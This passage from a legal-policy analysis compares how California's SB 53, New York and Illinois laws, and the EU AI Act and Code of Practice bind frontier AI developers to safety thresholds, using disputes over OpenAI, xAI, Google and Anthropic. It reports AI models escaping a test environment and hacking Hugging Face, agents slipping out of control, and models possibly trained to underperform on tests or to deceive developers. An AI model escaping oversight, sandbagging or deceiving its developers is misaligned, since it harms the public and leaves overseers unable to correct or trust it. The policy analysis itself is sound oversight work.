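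Enforcing plans can also discourage firms from making them. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing a measure worth $1 million to the firm, and a 10 percent chance of revealing one that the regulator will force it to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The firm should expect to lose $100,000 even before the cost of planning, so it is better off not planning. An AI company faces the same incentive when it decides how precise to make a threshold or how thoroughly to test a model. A publish-and-follow law therefore has to prescribe what a framework must contain as well as bind the company to it.

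The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball, would go some way towards making voluntary safety thresholds enforceable. A developer's framework would have to explain how the developer measures each threshold, what it will do when a model reaches one, who is responsible, and how far outsiders could reproduce the results. A violation would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act. But developers would choose their own thresholds, and the section on frameworks does not expressly require developers to follow their frameworks. The draft also classes a model's first crossing of a threshold as a "critical safety incident", which gives developers a reason to set their thresholds high.

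Requirements for plans can be too loose or too tight. Coglianese and Lazer warn that an inspector may have no fair way to decide whether a procedure is "appropriate", and that firms can exploit the ambiguity, whereas detailed requirements take away the flexibility that justified the approach. Massachusetts chose loose requirements for its law on toxic chemicals. Firms had to make a reasonable effort to find ways of using less, but did not have to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they identified. That is encouraging, but the state designed the process to find reductions that made economic sense for the firms, whereas delaying a profitable model would go against a developer's financial interest.

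The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is a better model for AI. It lists eight subjects that a plant's written instructions must cover, including emergency shutdown, and lets the plant decide what they say. An AI statute could likewise list the questions that every framework must answer about its thresholds, such as whose ability counts and who judges the result. The government would still need people able to judge the answers. In 2002 the General Accounting Office reported that inspectors were present in every meat plant but typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the companies' safety plans.

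### When a legal proxy stops tracking its purpose

Precise rules usually rely on a proxy for the harm they are meant to prevent. Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies on such a proxy unsuccessfully. The rule may be overinclusive, covering harmless conduct, or underinclusive, missing harmful conduct. Some mismatch is tolerable. A speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. New technology can widen the mismatch until the rule no longer serves its purpose.

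American export controls on supercomputers relied on a technical threshold that became outdated. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon caught up, and between 1994 and 2000 the government raised the limit six times, to 85 billion. By the late 1990s, buyers could also link unrestricted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the limit could not solve that problem, because the speed of a single machine no longer indicated how much computing power a buyer could assemble. The government nevertheless kept the metric until 2006.

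Training-compute thresholds are prone to the same failure. As computing power gets cheaper and algorithms need less of it, a fixed threshold ends up covering models that are no longer exceptional and missing capable models trained with less compute. Winter and Bullock cite an image-recognition task for which training a model to 93 percent accuracy cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training is no longer the only source of ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which work through a problem before answering and do better when given more computing power to do so. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047. Counting the operations is also difficult, because a drafter has to decide whether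 to include computation used to produce synthetic training data or used in failed training runs. Two states with the same threshold could cover different models if they answered these questions differently.

The cyber test in the regulator's rule above is also a proxy. A developer could train a model to do badly on the ten test networks while leaving it able to attack others. Criminals could also give the model tools the test did not include.

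Winter and Bullock recommend reviewing and updating a rule often and stating its purpose in its text, so that courts can interpret ambiguous words in light of that purpose. Bommasani and colleagues add that lawmakers should provide for replacing the metric as well as changing its value; the supercomputer controls needed their metric replaced.

Updating a rule quickly also depends on noticing its gaps quickly. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and sold them there. The department announced a new rule in October 2023 that took effect in less than a week, but a year had passed since the original restrictions. A general standard avoids this problem by forbidding the harm directly, as American antitrust law does with restraints of trade, but it brings back the cost and uncertainty of case-by-case judgement.

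### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that frontier AI law should be entity-based, covering companies because of their own characteristics rather than those of a particular model. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The identity and spending of the leading companies change more slowly than training methods and are easier for legislators to follow.

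One argument for regulating AI companies as institutions is that they resemble banks. American law regulates medicines largely product by product, because a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial firms as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. An AI company can likewise create serious risks that no test of a single model would reveal. It might let a rival government steal an important algorithm, fail to detect a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system.

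Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a duty that applies to each new model invites disputes about what counts as new. Entity-based regulation also avoids these disputes, because a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on the dangerous capabilities it has found, and again before any major decision that might add to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a dangerous capability triggered coverage, developers would have a reason not to look for it.

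A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Laws in other fields address this by treating companies under common control as one. Ball's draft does the same and counts 25 percent of voting interests as control. A harder problem is that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a spending threshold would miss their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, but they think the largest developers would still need separate regulation.

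The case for entity-based regulation is persuasive on whom a law should cover, but an entity-based law still needs a capability threshold to determine which models require safeguards. Such a law combines easily with a duty to publish and follow a framework, since both apply to the company as a whole. Combining it with approval before release is harder, because the regulator has to approve a specific model, and the law must then again define what counts as a new one.

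### Moving from principles to rules

A legislature can use different legal forms for different duties and change them over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places each requirement on a scale from broad principles, which Kaplow calls standards, to specific rules. A requirement should be specific only if people understand the risk and know what conduct would reduce it. A body with enough expertise, suitable incentives and the ability to make changes quickly should fill in the details. On this approach, a statute could already require every covered developer to test for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, and let a regulator set the test and the score later.

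For frontier AI as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles and having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them. They also recommend urgently building the regulator's capacity so that more rules can follow. They reason that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

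Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, which by their own analysis calls for either specific rules or considerable oversight. A legislature that enacted principles without paying for the oversight would leave companies to interpret their own duties. Rules need supervision too, and Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

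Laws do not always become more specific over time. American nuclear regulators started with detailed requirements but began moving towards broad principles in the 1990s, because the requirements had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident and were considered too burdensome. Those regulators had started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start with less expertise than the industry, which makes approval before release the most demanding of the four legal forms to introduce.

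| Form | Certainty | Adaptability | Expertise needed | Room for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow | High for procedural duties; low where the framework is vague | High, but the developer controls the changes | Moderate: inspectors must understand internal records and plans | Wide: weak thresholds, vague terms, late amendments |
| General standard | Low until courts or a code supply the details | High: the same words can cover new dangers | High in each case, for courts and expert witnesses | Moderate: no fixed score to stay below, but much to dispute |
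| Regulator's rule | High | Low, unless the regulator can replace tests quickly | High before the rule takes effect, and at each update | Moderate: training a model to do badly on the test, or staying just below the score |
| Approval before release | High on whether a release is lawful; lower on whether approval will come | Fairly high: the regulator can ask for new evidence with each application | Very high and continuous | Narrow for public releases; wider for internal use and updates to existing models |

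## State laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and Illinois all chose to require developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. The New York and Illinois laws closely resemble California's SB 53, so this section mostly discusses the text of SB 53.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, even when the developer started from an existing model, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenues, including those of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

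Under California's SB 53, only large developers have to write a framework, but every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's section on penalties, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only large developers, so a smaller company that broke these rules would face no fine under that section.

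A framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, internal governance, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer has to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It also has to describe how it applies safeguards based on those assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself.

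The developer therefore chooses its own thresholds, although the definition of catastrophic risk limits what they have to be about. Besides the figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, that definition lists three kinds of conduct by a model:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight;
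- escape from the control of its developer or user.

The definition's cyber item may not cover attacks in which a criminal directs a model through each step, because the criminal is arguably overseeing the model. A framework could therefore cover everything in the definition and still leave out this danger, which Google DeepMind's uplift threshold addresses.

California legislators considered amendments, described in a State Assembly committee analysis, that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and document their response. The enacted law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results with each new model, but it does not separately require them to announce that a model has exceeded a threshold.

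The framework is binding because the law says a large developer shall "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. Only the Attorney General may sue for a penalty. A developer can be liable just for failing to follow its framework, since the text does not require proof that anyone was harmed or that the company was careless.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Because the exemption covers only statements, a company that misread its own framework might have a defence for claiming that it had complied but, under the act's wording, not for failing to comply.

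The rules on revision are loose. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The act does not require a waiting period, forbid a weaker version, or set a standard for the justification. A company could therefore loosen a threshold just before a release and publish its reasons weeks afterwards. The Attorney General could argue that the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the text does not settle the point.

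From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine who is covered, but its remit does not include the thresholds inside the frameworks. A less prominent provision will help a prosecutor more. It lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years.

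### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, as Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. An earlier version would have banned certain releases, giving the state a standard independent of the companies' documents, but amendments removed the ban. The remaining differences from California's law are mostly administrative. Large developers must register with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers.

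Illinois's SB 315 also relies on published frameworks. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster described this in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first such requirement in any state. The bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to the law firm Akerman.

### How the law can reward vagueness

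Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have each built a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. Their frameworks contain these promises:

> *Alder.* If a model takes control of three or more of our ten test networks without human help, we will not release it until an outside firm has tested its safeguards.

> *Birch.* If a model gives significant uplift to serious cyberattacks, we will apply appropriate safeguards before release.

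Both companies run the same test, and each model takes control of five networks. Both install the same filters, skip the outside test because it would take a month, and release their models on the same day, so the danger to the public is the same.

| What the Attorney General has to prove | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| The model crossed the threshold | Five networks in the test record, against a limit of three | The uplift was "significant" and the attacks "serious" |
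| A promised safeguard was missing | No report from an outside firm | The filters were not "appropriate" |
| Likely outcome | Breach | No breach, or a long contest between experts |

If Alder also claims in its release report that it followed its framework, it has probably committed a second violation, whereas Birch could truthfully make the same claim.

Alder's lawyers could have avoided the problem by delaying the release or by raising the limit from three networks to six beforehand. They could also have adopted Birch's wording, which would protect the company for every later model as well.

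The law puts some limit on how little a framework can contain. The Attorney General can also seek a penalty when a developer fails to publish "a compliant document", and could fairly argue that Birch's single sentence does not describe how the company defines its threshold. But Birch could add several pages describing the tests it runs and the evidence its experts weigh, without committing to a result that would count as crossing the threshold.

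A case similar to Alder's arose before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with an unusually exact rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher recounts, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Under SB 53, this would have been about as simple a case as a prosecutor could hope for, yet xAI still had an argument about the rule's scope. A rival that had promised only "acceptable" honesty could have released the same model without having to explain anything. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, though one score does not show that the company trained towards the limit.

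The developer also helps determine when its reporting duties begin. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but lets the developer decide what counts as substantial, provided it describes how it does so. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the release was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers from this that the public had already been using an unannounced model. That inference may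 be wrong, but whether it is would matter much less if the statute defined a substantial modification, for instance by the size of the gain on a named test.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High for cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the designation as a precaution because it could not rule it out. The model had passed OpenAI's warning marks in tests involving hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications and operations against a simulated network.

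A High designation calls for several protections. One covers OpenAI's own heavy use of the model and is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research. The Midas Project, the watchdog group whose work Gallagher describes, alleged that OpenAI broke California law by releasing the model without this protection. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

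OpenAI explained in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High model required these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

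The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and weaker model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. It added that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous, and according to Gallagher, neither did Zvi Mowshowitz or Steven Adler.

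The system card narrows the dispute almost entirely to what the framework's wording meant on the day of the release. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that such monitoring does not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate" for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the framework required those safeguards, OpenAI came close to admitting that it lacked them. The company also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

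A court interpreting an ambiguous framework would find arguments on both sides. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would help the state. But when a law imposes penalties, they tend to interpret it in the defendant's favour. SB 53 tells courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, but that instruction concerns the act itself, and frameworks are written by companies.

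If OpenAI's reading prevailed, the state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. There is no accepted way to measure this, so uncertainty would protect the company. Yet OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution when it classified the model as High because it could not rule the capability out. Drafters can remove this inconsistency by stating, for each condition in a threshold, whether an inconclusive test counts as meeting it.

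The Midas Project's allegation deserved an investigation, because OpenAI conceded that its wording could be read the way the group read it, but the public record does not prove a violation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones on AI, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced any finding since.

Autonomy came up again in July, when OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped from their test environment during an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, asked where the missing safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range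 autonomy. The attack is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

It did raise a new question about OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but pointed out that the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this and promised a technical report after its review.

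In August, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that the company had paused some internal work on the model, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework, according to *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026). The threshold therefore led OpenAI to hold back significant work, but OpenAI decided when the threshold applied and was revising the framework that contained it at the same time.

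### Which document binds the company

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53, the California law it was written for, took effect. The company keeps this framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed it would probably find that it had, because it contains few commitments that Anthropic could break. Gallagher writes as a critic, but any audit that measures a company only against its own framework has this limitation.

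Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's earlier promise to pause. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky explained that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky did not blame SB 53, so the revision is poor evidence that the law made Anthropic retreat. The compliance framework is better evidence, because the company wrote it to satisfy the law. His remark still matters for legislators, because a legal penalty would add to the pressure he described.

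OpenAI has a separate compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which complicates the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because The Midas Project based its allegation on the Preparedness Framework. In her press coverage, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law in February, but described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment in July.

A prosecutor could argue from the wording of SB 53 that a company's voluntary safety policy counts as a frontier AI framework. The act defines such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That definition depends on what a document does, and both the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework seem to fit it. A company would answer that the act requires it to publish one framework, that it has done so, and that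 penalising it under a stricter voluntary policy would discourage companies from having such policies.

A company's own conduct could help decide whether a document counts as its framework under SB 53. The act requires a large developer's release report to summarise the risk assessments done under its framework, and allows the developer to use a system card to do this. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card reports assessments under the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI relied on that card to comply, it treated the Preparedness Framework as at least part of its framework under the act.

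The ban on false statements also gives voluntary policies some legal force, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have kept a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Attorney General could act on the claim even if that policy was not the binding document. The ban would not stop a company from openly abandoning a commitment, as Anthropic did in February.

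A legislature could deal with the uncertainty, and with last-minute changes, in a few lines:

> *Illustration.* A developer shall state in each release report which documents form its frontier AI framework. A change that raises a threshold or removes a safeguard takes effect 60 days after the developer publishes it and does not apply to a model the developer has already begun to assess.

Under this clause, OpenAI could not have relied on a clarification that it published with the model unless a court agreed that the clarification changed nothing. The waiting period could keep a company tied to a test that its own staff had found faulty, so the clause might let a state agency approve an earlier date. The clause would not fix a framework that contained too little from the start, because only a list of required contents can do that.

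### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no court had decided whether a developer violated SB 53 by departing from its framework, and no penalty under the act had become public. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until 2027. California's most visible action concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report under SB 53.

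In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, and his office said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI. The suit also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

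The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The allegations still resemble those of a case under that act. The state contends that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

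The choice of laws is understandable, because SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, but the state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. A nuisance claim also does not depend on how OpenAI worded a threshold. Private groups have even more reason to use other laws, because they cannot sue for penalties under SB 53. Four of them, led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued five developers under the unfair competition law in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

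### What publication achieves

Supporters can point out that these laws improve the behaviour of the least careful companies. xAI's first draft framework, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and the company published a fuller version six months after its own deadline. It faced no consequences for either. A large developer that published placeholders, or nothing, would now be breaking California law.

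Publication also gives outsiders evidence. The Midas Project had no access to OpenAI's records, but it could identify a commitment, a release date and a safeguard that seemed to be missing because the framework and the system card were both public. OpenAI published such documents before any law required it to, so this evidence is not all due to SB 53. But the law now requires the company to keep publishing them, and false statements in them carry a legal risk. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks also have legal protection if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, who can then ask for records that no outsider has seen.

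A company that weakens a binding framework must do so publicly and give reasons. This bars a less open company from quietly weakening its own binding framework, though it would not have prevented Anthropic's retreat, which was public anyway. Legislators can then see which commitments companies give up under pressure. These commitments most need a rule that does not depend on the company's consent.

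Gallagher cites Dean Ball's argument that SB 53's failure to prescribe standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Like the companies' own defence of loose wording, this argument is persuasive for technical tests but not for the choice of binding document or the timing of amendments. Johnston's description of the resulting minimum is unkind but fair: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

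In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors, though they might also be necessary. The risk to smaller competitors is reduced because SB 53 currently applies only to developers of very large models, and its framework duty only to those with high revenues. The proposal would also fill a gap in the current act. If a model escapes from a test environment, a developer whose framework promises little about monitoring those environments violates few of its commitments. A direct duty to monitor would apply to both Alder and Birch, whatever their frameworks contained.

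## The European Union: a general duty filled in by a code of practice

Under the state laws, what Alder and Birch must do about a dangerous model depends mainly on their own frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires both companies, whatever their frameworks say, to assess and mitigate any "systemic risk" their general-purpose models pose. A voluntary Code of Practice describes, step by step, how a developer can do this, using a plan that the developer writes and a regulator reads.

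### Which models the Act covers

The duty applies to general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. *Article 51*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. When better algorithms or hardware make the threshold out of date, the Commission must amend it and can also add benchmarks, whereas American regulators spent years raising a single number for supercomputers.

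A developer can contest the presumption and avoid the strict duties by showing that its model lacks the presumed capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. The notification may include arguments that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a failed challenge does not postpone compliance.

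The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. CSIS found that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against attack. It does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

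### From a risk to a decision

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Suppose Birch, whose framework promises "appropriate safeguards" if a model gives "significant uplift to serious cyberattacks", signs the code and wants to sell its model in Europe.

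Birch first has to identify the risks, including four that are compulsory for every signatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, such as risks to infrastructure or democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

It then analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out the paths from model to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a word such as "moderate".

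Next, Birch needs criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, these must include "systemic risk tiers", which are the code's version of capability thresholds. Birch has to define "measurable" tiers "in terms of model capabilities", including at least one "that has not been reached by the model". If a model passes the highest tier, Birch therefore has to write another. In the framework, Birch also lists the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will reach the next one.

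These requirements go further than some companies' voluntary policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but by signing the code, the company committed to a measurable cyber tier in the framework it gives the EU.

When Birch compares its model with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after testing, abilities that the tests failed to draw out, and safeguards that users get around. Uncertainty therefore counts against release to some extent, whereas uncertainty about autonomy could have protected OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

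Birch may proceed with developing the model, using it internally or selling it only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, Birch must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

By the time the model goes on sale, Birch must normally give a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, Birch explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and what would make the explanation fail. Birch also includes all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. If no independent evaluator took part, Birch has to show that one of the code's exceptions applied.

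A deliberate change that materially undermines the explanation requires a new assessment before customers get the changed model. The code's examples include giving a model more computing power when it answers. Google, a signatory, defended its Deep Think update partly by saying that the new mode ran on an existing model. Under the code, running on an existing model would not by itself settle whether the update needed a new assessment.

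### How far the developer chooses its own line

Birch's original threshold would fail under the code, because "significant uplift" is not measurable as it stands. The AI Office could object to the wording without proving anything about the model. But Birch could replace it with this:

> *Birch, revised.* A model reaches our cyber tier if it takes control of eight or more of our ten test networks without human help.

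This tier is measurable, and Birch's model, which took control of five networks, falls below it. No provision in the code rules out eight networks as too high a threshold. The glossary doesn't define "measurable" or "acceptable", although it describes other things quite exactly, such as the outside attackers developers must guard against, who have roughly the strength of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. METR published a template with a sample cyber tier for companies to adapt, but the sample is not part of the code.

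CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but considers the advance commitment critical because a company that has fixed its criteria cannot adjust its tolerance when it wants to release a model. The code only partly prevents this. Birch has to finalise its first framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale, but it may revise the framework later without a waiting period. For each revision, it must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the full text within five business days. Birch could still raise its tier from eight networks to nine shortly before a release, though it would have to defend the change to a regulator.

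The AI Office has several grounds for rejecting the tier of eight. Birch must justify how its tiers ensure that risk is acceptable, so it would have to explain why the public is safe from a model that can take over seven networks. The tier must also be "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The framework as a whole must be at least state of the art, so if Alder treats three networks as the limit, the AI Office can ask Birch why it needs eight. Under the code's first objective, following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act's duties, so Birch is still bound by Article 55 even if it has completed every step.

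The AI Office would still have to win an argument about how much risk is tolerable, with expert evidence on both sides. The code largely solves the problem of vague wording, but a clearly worded threshold could still be too high.

### Signing, not signing and later standards

Article 55 applies to every covered developer, whether or not it signs the code. Signing affects how the developer shows that it complies.

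| Route | What the developer shows | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | That it follows the code | The Commission accepts the code as an adequate tool, but following it is not conclusive |
| Harmonised standard | That it meets a European standard written at the Commission's request | The law presumes compliance, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| Neither | "Alternative adequate means of compliance" | The Commission assesses those means |

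The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, and it promises them more predictability and less paperwork. When the first companies signed, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. But the code is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself a violation of the Act. The Commission would have to connect the breach to Article 55, whereas in California failing to follow a framework is itself a violation.

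By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with thresholds. Meta declined to sign, and China's leading developers were not on the list of signatories. All these companies have the same duties for any covered model they place on the EU market, whether or not they signed.

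Developers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published. A standard would give them more legal protection, because the Commission would have to overcome a presumption in their favour. If the standard contained a weak cyber threshold, the AI Office would find that threshold harder to challenge than Birch's.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

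The AI Office can now demand a developer's documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also test a model itself when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can obtain access to the model for these tests, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run them.

*Article 93* lists what the European Commission may then request. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern matters such as documentation and copyright, but the list does not include compliance with Article 55. It can request new safeguards against systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This request is more drastic but does not require such a concern. Like every request,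 it must only be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A drafter who borrows from Article 93 should add an explicit power to order compliance with the main safety duty.

Article 93 also lets the Commission make a voluntary promise legally binding. If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and close the matter. Birch might offer to have an outside firm test its filters before it sells any model that controls five networks. Once the Commission accepted, Birch could no longer drop the promise by revising its framework. The Commission can also insist on a named test and a date before it accepts, which the California Attorney General cannot do when a company writes its framework.

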